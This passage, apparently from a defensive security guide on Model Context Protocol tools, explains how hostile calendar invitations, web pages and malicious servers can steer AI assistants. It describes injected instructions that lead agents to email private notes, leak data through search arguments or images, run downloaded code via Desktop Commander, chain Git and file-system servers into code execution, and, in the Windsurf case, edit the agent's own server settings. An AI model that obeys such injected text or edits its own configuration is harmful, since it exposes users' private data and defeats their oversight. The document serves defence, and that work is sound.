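| Field | What `list_events` returned before | What the acting model receives now |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 10:00 and 10:30 tomorrow | The same times, after a date check |
| Organiser | A name chosen by the stranger | "Outside the firm", from a fixed list |
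| Title and location | The stranger's text | Placeholders |
| Description | An agenda and the instruction about the customer notes | A placeholder |

The assistant can still find free times, warn of clashes and count the day's meetings. The host can show the salesperson the title and agenda as plain text on her screen without giving them to the acting model. MCP lets a server mark content as meant for the user, though that label works only if the host follows it. The assistant can no longer gather documents for each agenda item, because it doesn't know what the items are.

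For the customer she is meeting, `get_contact_notes` might change as follows.

| Field | What the tool returned before | What the acting model receives now |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stage | "Negotiation" | "Negotiation", from a fixed list |
| Phone number and contract value | Both | Neither, unless she asks for them |
| Notes | Four pages by several authors | A placeholder |
| Renewal date | Somewhere in the notes | 1 December, found by the quarantined model |
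| Open complaint | Somewhere in the notes | Yes, found by the quarantined model |

The acting model can't summarise the notes in full, because any free-text summary could pass on an instruction. The quarantined model can write a summary for the salesperson to read on her screen, but a hostile passage might distort it, and she would have to open the notes to find out. She also can't ask the acting model to use the summary for its next step, such as choosing which products to offer based on what the customer said about a competitor. FIDES and CaMeL can pass such text to another tool without the acting model reading it, but they can't let that model reason freely about the text without exposing the model to it.

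If she only wants to prepare for a meeting, she loses little. An assistant that handles support tickets from start to finish would lose much of its value, because the customer's description of the problem largely determines what the assistant has to do.

### Requests that carry data out

A read request can also leak data through its arguments. If an outside company runs the CRM, an injected instruction could make the assistant search for a "customer" whose name is a passage from a private note. The search finds nothing, but the passage is now in the company's log. If the host shows the salesperson the arguments before sending them, she can stop the search. The Model Context Protocol page on tools also warns developers not to copy sensitive arguments into the message headers, where intermediaries on the network can read them.

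A tool should have a fixed destination wherever possible. The firm's administrator can set the CRM's address once, so that the tool has no argument the model could use to name another server. The tool should also refuse redirects to other addresses. A general web fetch tool can't have a fixed destination, because it has to open addresses chosen at the time of the call. The firm can restrict it to approved sites, but then the assistant can't research a new customer whose site isn't on the list.

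Restricting a tool's arguments limits what a request can carry to a permitted destination. `get_contact_notes` could accept only an existing customer number instead of free text. The host could also allow only customers whom the salesperson has named or is due to meet, as long as it counts only meetings that she or a colleague entered. The stranger could then no longer choose whose notes the assistant opens. But the salesperson also couldn't ask which customers have complained about late deliveries, since answering that requires searching every customer's notes.

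Even a customer number can carry information. With 1,024 possible customers, each request can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so three requests could encode any nine-digit phone number (1,024³ is just over a billion). This matters only if the attacker can see the requests, for example by running the server. Limiting the number of requests slows such a leak but doesn't prevent it.

An assistant with only read tools can also leak data through its answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe attacks that, like ForcedLeak, send private data out when the host loads an image in the model's answer. Loading the image isn't a tool call, so no tool approval or argument check applies.

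The host should therefore not automatically load remote images, link previews or the resource links that MCP tools can return. The assistant can still show charts, because a tool result can contain the image data and displaying it requires no further request. Images from the web won't appear unless the firm approves their domains, and it has to make sure that none of those domains has expired, as one approved by Salesforce had.

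The salesperson could still click a link that contains private data. To prevent this, the host can make a link clickable only if a server returned that exact address, so the model can't have added anything to it. Links that the model builds, such as a map search for a customer's office, would appear as plain text.

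## Protecting tools that write or send

The host can still decide what the model may do with a customer's notes after `get_contact_notes` returns them, but it can't stop an email after `send_email` has run. Before each write call, the host therefore has to determine whether the salesperson wants this action with these arguments. The arguments matter because the email she wants and the one the stranger wants may differ only in the recipient's address.

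How strict the check should be depends on where the effects land and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Call | Where the effect lands | Can she reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a phone number in the CRM | Inside the firm | Yes, if the CRM keeps earlier values |
| Delete a file permanently | On her laptop | Only from a backup |
| Share a document with a customer | Outside | She can withdraw access, but the customer may have a copy |
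| Send an email | Outside | No |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws a similar line between actions that affect only the user's own environment and those that also affect other people, money or the physical world. Some calls cross it unnoticed. Adding a participant to a meeting changes the salesperson's own calendar, but the calendar service usually sends that person an invitation. *SPILLWAY* (2026), which describes a check on outgoing calls, therefore counts meeting participants and recipients of shared files as outside targets. (`destructiveHint` doesn't record this difference.)

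### Approving one exact call

If the salesperson approves an email, the host must send exactly that email. IntentFlow, the system presented in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026), hashes the tool's name and all its arguments when it allows a call. It hashes them again just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also ties the user's confirmation to the complete call, so changing one character of the address invalidates the approval.

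A matching hash doesn't prevent someone from using an approval twice, or after the data has changed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) accepts each confirmation only once, and only if the data hasn't changed since the confirmation was given. It also records a call before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a payment whose outcome is still unknown. If an attachment is passed as a file name, the hash covers only the name, so the host should also hash the file's contents.

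### Where the recipient came from

The host can check some arguments without asking the salesperson. Ameur and colleagues call an argument "authority-bearing" if it can change whom or what a call reaches. In `send_email`, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body are content. The host can apply a stricter rule to the recipient than to the content, as a FIDES policy can. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes PACT, a system in which a web page may supply an email's body but never its recipient.

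The salesperson asked about tomorrow and named no recipient. The address in the proposed tool call appears only in the stranger's invitation, so the host can block the call.

An address from a trusted source can still be the wrong one. For example, a user might ask for a summary to be sent to her manager, and the model might pick the legal department's address from the company directory. IntentFlow therefore also compares the address with the recipients that the request authorises. In 50 tests with wrong values from trusted sources, checking origin alone let all 50 through, while IntentFlow blocked them all. Accepting only values written word for word in the request also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate requests because they used phrases such as "my manager". IntentFlow looks up such phrases in a directory that somebody has to maintain.

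In the main test of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded against the check on origin and 24 against IntentFlow. IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments. The 24 attacks that got past it all changed content, such as an email's subject or a file's text. A stranger could therefore still put a fraudulent link in an email that the salesperson wants to send to a customer.

The researchers gave IntentFlow the correct meaning of each request and told it which documents contained injections. The results show that the comparison works, but a real host would have to interpret the request and identify the injections itself. When the researchers used software to infer the roles of arguments in other companies' tools, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. IntentFlow also accepts any address written in the request, so if the salesperson pastes the invitation into her question, it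 will accept the stranger's address.

Some requests don't specify the recipient's address, so the assistant has to find it in the data. If a user asks it to reply to the organiser of tomorrow's meeting, for example, the address has to come from the invitation. *SPILLWAY* accepts addresses from structured fields, such as a sender or participant, but that rule alone could admit a stranger who organised his own meeting, because his address would also appear in such a field. *Environment Steering* (2026) lets an agent add a participant only if the address appears in a meeting request it received, and has a model judge whether an attacker planted it, so the safeguard again relies on a model.

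Here the host would do better to ask the salesperson and tell her that the address comes from outside the firm. In another test by Ameur and colleagues, IntentFlow completed 14 of 30 legitimate requests to network services when it blocked every uncertain case, and 28 when it could ask the user, assuming the user always answered correctly.

Checking the origin also fails if someone has changed a customer's address in the CRM, because the false address still comes from the expected tool. *Standing, Not Truth* quotes this limitation from the paper on AuthGraph, a similar system.

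### Lists, drafts and limits

A firm could restrict `send_email` to colleagues and existing customers. This rule applies whatever the model has read, but it doesn't stop an email from going to the wrong permitted recipient. In Ameur and colleagues' tests with trusted sources, a simplified version of an allowlist system called Progent let through all 15 attacks that substituted the wrong recipient. The rule would also block salespeople from emailing new people, which is part of their job.

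The assistant must not be able to extend the list of permitted recipients. Otherwise, an injected instruction could add a stranger as a contact and then email them. *SPILLWAY* prevents this by ignoring addresses that the agent's own writes have introduced. Full addresses are safer entries than domains. Permitting a webmail provider's domain admits everyone with an account there, and a domain can expire, as in ForcedLeak.

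The assistant could instead save its emails as drafts for the salesperson to send. If its credentials don't allow sending, an injected instruction can't make it send an email. She has to open each draft, but she sees it in her own mail program, where she is used to checking recipients. A delay before sending is more convenient, but it only helps if she notices the email in time.

For changes inside the firm, an undo function can replace many requests for confirmation. The CRM can keep earlier values, and deleted files can stay in a recovery folder that the assistant isn't allowed to empty. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding assistant in auto mode edits files in the user's project without a separate check because the user can review the changes through version control.

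The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends removing write permissions that a task doesn't need, issuing short-lived tokens and, where possible, limiting authorization to particular tool parameters. For example, a token might allow the assistant to email only one customer for ten minutes, if the mail service supports such restrictions. The short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It doesn't prevent the assistant from following a stranger's instruction while the token is valid.

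Limits on the number and value of an agent's actions cap the damage it can do. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, limits the number of calls each agent can make and blocks any beyond that. This could stop an agent from following an injected instruction to email every customer, but a single email can contain all the notes on one customer. Limits work better for payments. An assistant limited to five payments a day of up to €200 each can lose at most €1,000 a day.

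Against the stranger's invitation, the safeguards compare as follows.

| Safeguard for `send_email` | Does it keep the notes from the stranger? |
|---|---|
| Approval tied to the exact arguments | Only if the salesperson notices the address |
| Recipient must come from her request | Yes, because she named nobody |
| List of permitted recipients | Yes, unless the stranger is on it |
| Drafts only | Yes, unless she sends the draft |
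| Delay before sending | Only if she cancels in time |
| Short-lived token | No |
| Limit of 20 emails a day | No |

Checking where the recipient's address came from is the best fit. It stops this attack even if the salesperson isn't paying attention, and still lets her write to a new customer whose address she types herself.

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's engineers report that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

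The same post describes a more informative experiment, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

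Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so an independent test would be useful. The testers also had none of their own data at risk. And a salesperson may read an email to her customer more carefully than a programmer reads a command. But the decline over a session suggests that each extra question makes the next one less effective.

Users also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and the prompt didn't give the user enough information in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

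### What the dialog must show

A dialog should take its information from the actual call, because a manipulated model can describe the call falsely. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies this to agents that use web pages, taking the recipient, amount and destination from the page element the agent is about to use. If a button labelled "Continue" sends data to another site, the user sees the true destination. For `send_email`, the salesperson needs to see every full address, the body and the attachments, and whether each address came from her or from an outsider.

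A user who sees every detail of a tool call may still lack the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. An injected note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can discover the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

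The researchers tested four dialogs with 80 volunteers, 20 for each dialog. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Information in the dialog | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
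| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last dialog quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action and briefly states the combined effect the agent's steps would have. Users can open the events behind that statement. Most of the improvement came from the added information. It is uncertain whether arranging it better also helped, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the last two dialogs did equally badly, with users approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each.

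Even with the best dialog, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. At work, an unsafe request may turn up once in thousands, and people will expect it less. Better dialogs also take longer. Fifty decisions a day would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the dialog about consequences.

### Asking less often

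Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, but they evidently don't approve plans automatically. This supports asking users fewer questions about larger decisions, but they still have to be asked before the action takes effect. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically work through a task without stopping and leave the user to inspect the result, which is too late if the agent has already sent an email.

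Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of approval prompts isn't enough. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

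The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the actions came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked. The designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the worse decisions.

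The host should therefore decide whether to prompt the user based on what is unusual about a call. If the salesperson named the recipient and the email contains nothing restricted, the host can send it without a prompt. If she asked for a reply but the address comes from an invitation, the host should prompt her first. If she never asked for an email and only the invitation mentions the address, the host should block the call.

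A classifier can take over some of the remaining decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) observes that commercial agents tend to offer AI-based checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text in an invitation can't reach it directly. If the user had only asked about tomorrow's meetings, a tool call to email an outsider would look out of place.

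Anthropic acknowledges that withholding tool results from the classifier prevents it from distinguishing values the agent found in its data from values the agent made up. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

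### A mail server that copied every message

All these safeguards inspect the call before it reaches the mail server. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a server that altered emails after receiving correct calls. The package, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not previously published its MCP server on npm.

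The scale of the theft is unknown. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports only 1,643 downloads in total. The clean versions may have had little time to gain users' trust, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

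Suppose the salesperson had used this server to send a quote. The host would have shown her the right customer, subject and text, and she would have been right to approve them. The hash would have matched, because the server would have received exactly what she approved. The recipient would have come from her request and been on the firm's list. The server would then have added the BCC, sent the email and reported success. Neither she nor the model could have seen the extra address, even with a more detailed dialog. A confirmation request from the server wouldn't have helped either, because the same server would have written it.

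A firm that compared version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 before running it would have found the new line. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning the version and hash of each package, approving servers individually and introducing updates in stages. The hash has to cover the code as well as the tool's description. A firm whose first install was 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code, but requiring Postmark's own signature would have kept the package out.

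Holding back every new version for two weeks would also have worked in this case. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a warning in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. However, the same policy would delay urgent security fixes.

Once the server is running, something outside its control has to check each email as sent. The mail service can do this because it receives every recipient's address, including those in the BCC field. If the firm's recipient list applied there, the service could reject the extra copy. Otherwise, the firm can compare the service's log with the calls its users approved and raise an alarm over any additional address, but this reveals the theft only after the first email. Koi and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advises affected users to search their mail logs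 for such copies, remove the package and replace any credentials they sent through it. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

A network filter would have missed this theft because the copy went through the permitted mail service. It would miss the stranger's email for the same reason. The filter would be needed against a server that uploads the text directly to its developer's website, because mail logs would not record the upload.

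## Protecting tools that run code

An honest server can upload data just as easily if the assistant can run commands. With `run_command`, the model can make the salesperson's laptop send a file to any website.

A command runs as a process, which is a running program. Unless someone restricts them, the process and every program it starts have the same rights as the account that ran the command. On the salesperson's laptop, those rights include access to her files, saved logins and network connection, so a single command can get around safeguards that work well for her other tools.

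| Safeguard on another tool | How a command can get around it |
|---|---|
| `send_email` accepts only permitted recipients | Upload the notes to a website |
| The token for `get_contact_notes` covers only her 60 customers | Open an export of the whole customer database that she saved last month |
| `list_events` withholds the stranger's description | Read the copy of the calendar that her mail program keeps on the laptop |
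| The host compares tool descriptions with stored hashes | Replace the stored hashes |

The CRM will still refuse requests for other customers' records, but it can't protect copies that have already left it.

### Approving and listing commands

The host could ask the salesperson to approve each command, but repeated requests cause fatigue, and the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, `make`, a program used to build software, carries out whatever steps it finds in a file in the current folder. The complete command shown for approval may be only the word `make`. To judge it, she would have to read and understand the file, then check any script it starts or downloads.

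A list of permitted commands needs no prompts, but many harmless-looking programs can start other programs. Flowise, a platform for building AI agents, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters from their arguments. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how the company's researchers bypassed both checks in one step by passing their own command as an argument to npx, a permitted program that developers use to download and run JavaScript packages.

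Allowing only specific operations is safer than allowing whole programs. If the salesperson uses `run_command` only to turn monthly sales figures into a chart, a developer can replace it with a `make_chart` tool that accepts a month from a fixed list and always runs the same script. The developer should also pass the month to the script as a separate argument, because a command line assembled as text goes through a shell, which may treat certain characters as the start of another command.

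But people connect execute tools to make requests that no developer foresaw. For those requests, the host needs limits that apply to any command.

### Limiting the process

A process in a sandbox can reach only what someone has placed there. Suppose the salesperson asks for a spreadsheet analysis that requires new code. The host copies the spreadsheet into a container, a type of sandbox with its own file system, runs the code there and copies the chart out. Meanwhile, the stranger's invitation contains instructions for the assistant to download a program, search for customer data and upload it, and each safeguard stops part of this attack.

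| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated file system | Searching her documents or planting a program that starts at login | Anything done to the spreadsheet |
| No inherited credentials | Using her CRM token or mail login | Passwords written in the spreadsheet |
| Egress closed by default | Downloading the program and uploading data | Data returned to the model as output |
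| Disposable environment | A planted program that waits for the next task | Harm during this task, and files copied out |
| Low privileges | Changing system settings inside the container | Everything an ordinary account may do there |
| Checked arguments | Options that make a permitted program do something else | Valid but harmful values |

A process gets its environment variables from whatever started it, and local MCP servers are supposed to read their credentials from those variables. If a host gave all its servers the same variables, `run_command` would receive the CRM token. According to code quoted by the security company Cantina, the official Python library gives each server a default set of variables plus any in that server's settings. Other credentials are in files, such as a browser's saved logins, so the salesperson's home folder also has to stay outside the sandbox. Archestra's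 *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends this for every local server, along with closing egress and passing only the variables the server needs.

Blocking outbound network traffic is the strongest protection against data theft, because stolen data can't reach the attacker. Exceptions are difficult because some are much riskier than others. If the analysis needs exchange rates, the firm can allow connections to one address that supplies them. Allowing a site where anyone can create an account is much more dangerous, because an attacker can use an account there both to host a program for the process to fetch and to receive stolen data. The filter also has to cover domain name (DNS) lookups, which can carry data to an attacker's server a few characters at a time.

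A sandbox on a cloud service also needs to block access to some internal addresses. Model Context Protocol's security guide warns, when discussing a different attack, that cloud providers' metadata addresses can expose credentials to software that queries them. A rule that blocks only outside websites would leave those addresses reachable.

Low privileges also make it harder for a process to escape its container. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process out. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it gives better separation, but it usually takes longer to start and uses more memory.

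These limits are useful for every local server, including those with no execute tool. A sandbox would have hidden the user's financial files from the wallpaper tool that began uploading them, but it would not have stopped the mail server from copying every message.

The security guide recommends, but does not require, that clients start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let users grant more when needed. Model Context Protocol's security policy makes whoever deploys a local server with reduced privileges responsible for isolating it, and warns that the connection to such a server "is not a sandbox".

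### Harm inside the sandbox and after it

The analysis needs the spreadsheet in the sandbox, so an injected command can delete rows or change figures. Working on a copy protects the original, but the salesperson may still present a false chart to her manager. If she asked for corrections to the spreadsheet itself, the host has to copy a changed version back. It can list the changed cells first, though this is much less practical for ten thousand cells than for ten.

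The code's output leaves the sandbox. If the code prints a cell that contains a stranger's instruction, the instruction enters the context of a model that can call `send_email`. NHI Management Group's *How do sandboxed MCP servers still create security risk?* similarly notes that a sandboxed server can influence a client's next action. The output should therefore carry the same labels as the input.

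If an assistant writes a program in a sandbox and a programmer then runs it on her own computer, the sandbox has only delayed any harm the program does. She has to review the program before running it or keep running it under the same limits.

### A calendar event that ran code

The browser security company LayerX demonstrated on 9 February 2026 how a calendar invitation can reach an execute tool. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* concerns MCP servers that Claude Desktop users can install with one click. These servers run with the user's full rights, unlike Chrome extensions, which run in a sandbox. The test combined access to Google Calendar with Desktop Commander, a local server that can run commands.

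The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download a project from a public website and run its build file. Claude passed them to Desktop Commander, which carried them out without a confirmation prompt. LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't report how many times it tried it.

Anthropic declined to change the product. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said the problem "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose their local servers and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that the targeted user must have installed the tools deliberately and allowed them to run without prompts.

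That would explain why no prompt appeared, and it makes LayerX's own severity rating of 10 out of 10 look high. LayerX also gives no breakdown of the 10,000 users and 50 extensions it considers affected. The attack needs both a source of outside text and a tool that runs commands, so fewer people may be exposed to it.

Anthropic's reply is less convincing about what the user agreed to. Someone who lets Claude run commands for her work hasn't agreed to let anyone who can send her an invitation choose them. Google, by comparison, had added defences after the calendar attack on Gemini. The request's wording complicates the case because "take care of it" does ask Claude to act on the events. A person might have read it as a request to sort out clashes, as LayerX thinks a human assistant would.

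LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a local execute tool without the user's explicit, informed consent at least once. But Anthropic says the user had already given something close to a single general consent. For consent to protect her, she would have to approve the particular command after seeing that it came from an invitation. Otherwise, the host can apply the session labels described earlier and block `run_command` once an outsider's text has entered the context.

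A sandbox would help even if the host got this wrong. If the sandbox blocked outbound connections, the download would fail. However, the project was on GitHub, which many programmers would allow. In that case the code would run, but it could access only the files in the sandbox.

### Three flaws in the Git server

Git is a program that records successive versions of the files in a folder, called a repository. Anthropic's mcp-server-git gives an assistant tools for common Git operations but no general way to run commands. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains how hostile text in a project description, an issue or a web page could still lead an assistant to run an attacker's code through the server.

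| Flaw | Cause | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` accepted any folder | Turn a private folder into a repository and bring its files into the model's context | Removal of `git_init` |
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server never compared the folder in a call with the one the user had configured | Reach any repository on the computer | Stricter checks on the folder |
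| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed values to Git unchecked | Have Git treat a value as an option and overwrite a file | Rejection of option-like values and of any that don't match a version in the repository |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the last fix, which is a good example of checking arguments. The repaired Git server accepts only values that Git can match to an existing version, whereas Flowise tried to remove dangerous characters. Coinlive reports that `git_init` was removed to fix the first flaw.

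OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) concerns a setting that was supposed to confine an MCP server to one repository. The server itself was responsible for enforcing this limit and didn't. If the operating system had given the process access only to that repository's folder, the missing check would have exposed little else.

The attack became much more serious when the assistant could also use Anthropic's file-system server, which writes files. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings during certain operations. An injected instruction could make the assistant create a repository with the Git server, write a command into the repository's settings with the file-system server, and then have Git add a file, which ran the command. Cyata first considered planting a script for Git to run, but Git requires such scripts to be marked as executable, and the file-writing tools didn't do that. The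 researchers then found a Git feature without this requirement.

Each server's tools could pass as read or write tools, but together they worked as an execute tool. A host that classifies servers one at a time would miss this. Severity scores for individual flaws likewise reflect little of the risk that a second server adds. INCIBE scores CVE-2025-68144 at 6.3 out of 10 and OSV scores CVE-2025-68145 at 6.4, both medium. Code editors with built-in file writing could also take the place of the file-system server, though Cyata notes that some of these routes have since become more restricted.

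Cyata reported the missing folder checks on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day. Anthropic accepted the findings in September, after a second report showed code execution, and committed the fix on 17 December. INCIBE lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) list 2025.12.18, so it is safer to install 2025.12.18 or later.

The fixes, as described, don't change how Git treats the settings of a permitted repository. If a file-system server can write to those settings, the same combination could probably still run a command there. A firm that uses both servers should block write access to Git's settings and run the Git server in a sandbox. Separate sandboxes won't prevent the attack if both servers can write to the same repository, but they would limit the command's reach to what the Git server's sandbox contains.

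### The command that starts a server

In the calendar and Git cases, hostile text made a model misuse a server that was already running. On 15 April 2026, OX Security published a different complaint about how local servers start. A host keeps a command for each local server in its settings. The client runs that command, then exchanges messages with the new process over standard input and output (STDIO).

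OX found that MCP's official libraries run this command without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run. No model has to be involved. This is dangerous when an untrusted person or program can set the command, as in these products from OX's report.

| Product | Who could set the command | Did the attack need a model? |
|---|---|---|
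| LangFlow, a platform for building AI workflows | Anyone who could open its web interface | No |
| Letta, a platform for AI agents | Any logged-in user who altered a request | No |
| Flowise | A user who got past the list of permitted commands | No |
| Windsurf, a code editor | The editor's own agent, after reading a hostile website | Yes |

LangFlow's developers meant it to run locally, but OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet. Letta's interface offered only remote servers, but the service also accepted settings for local ones. OX says it ran commands on six live services and made more than 30 disclosures. OX's table of ten affected products lists three as patched, while SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports more than ten patched vulnerabilities.

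OX calls this a systemic flaw at the core of MCP. It says the libraries have been downloaded over 150 million times and up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, described the launch method as a secure default and said that developers must check the input. MCP's security policy similarly states that a malicious local server can run any code because the user has started it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's only apparent response was to add advice to use the launch method with caution.

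Outside experts disagreed about the research. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*) that it revealed "a shocking gap". Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the security company ARMO, accepts in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that the affected products had real flaws but rejects the claim about MCP itself. He points out that Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, has started processes from a similar settings file since about 2015. He considers some other developer tools worse because they run such commands as soon as someone opens a folder, whereas Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server.

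OX has shown that several products let outsiders run commands, and that a library which accepts any command without a warning makes this mistake easy. These findings do not show that every MCP installation is exposed, since the downloads include software with a fixed launch command that no outsider can change. OX also got a harmless test server into nine of eleven public registries. This poor vetting is a separate problem, because a user who installs a malicious server will run its code however carefully the library handles the launch command.

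Anthropic is right that a library for starting local programs has to start programs, but that is no reason for the library not to warn developers. OX proposes, among other things, a setting that developers must switch on before a program can accept launch commands from users. This would take little work and might have made LangFlow's developers reconsider their web form. A list of permitted commands in the library would help less, because it would have to include npx, which many ordinary servers need to start and which OX used to get past Flowise's list. OX's claim that one change to the libraries would protect every product built on them is therefore too strong.

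Prompt injection is part of the dispute because of OX's demonstration on Windsurf. The user copied a prompt from an attacker's website, and the site gave Windsurf different text from what the user had seen. The agent then added a server to its own settings, and Windsurf immediately ran the launch command. OX says this needed no user interaction, which seems to mean none after the user had copied the prompt. Hirschberg regards this as the new problem. Developers designed such settings files assuming a person would review them, but an agent can now edit them after reading untrusted text.

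The salesperson's host can prevent this by keeping its settings outside every folder the assistant can write to, including through `run_command`. Hirschberg also recommends pinning an approved settings file by its hash, as direnv does. When a client offers one-click installation, MCP's security guide requires it to show the full, exact launch command, label it as dangerous and wait for approval. The Model Context Protocol proposal on one-click installation warns that users get used to running anything labelled as an MCP server. The dialog will often show even a careful user only a package's name, not its code, so a newly approved server should still start in a sandbox.
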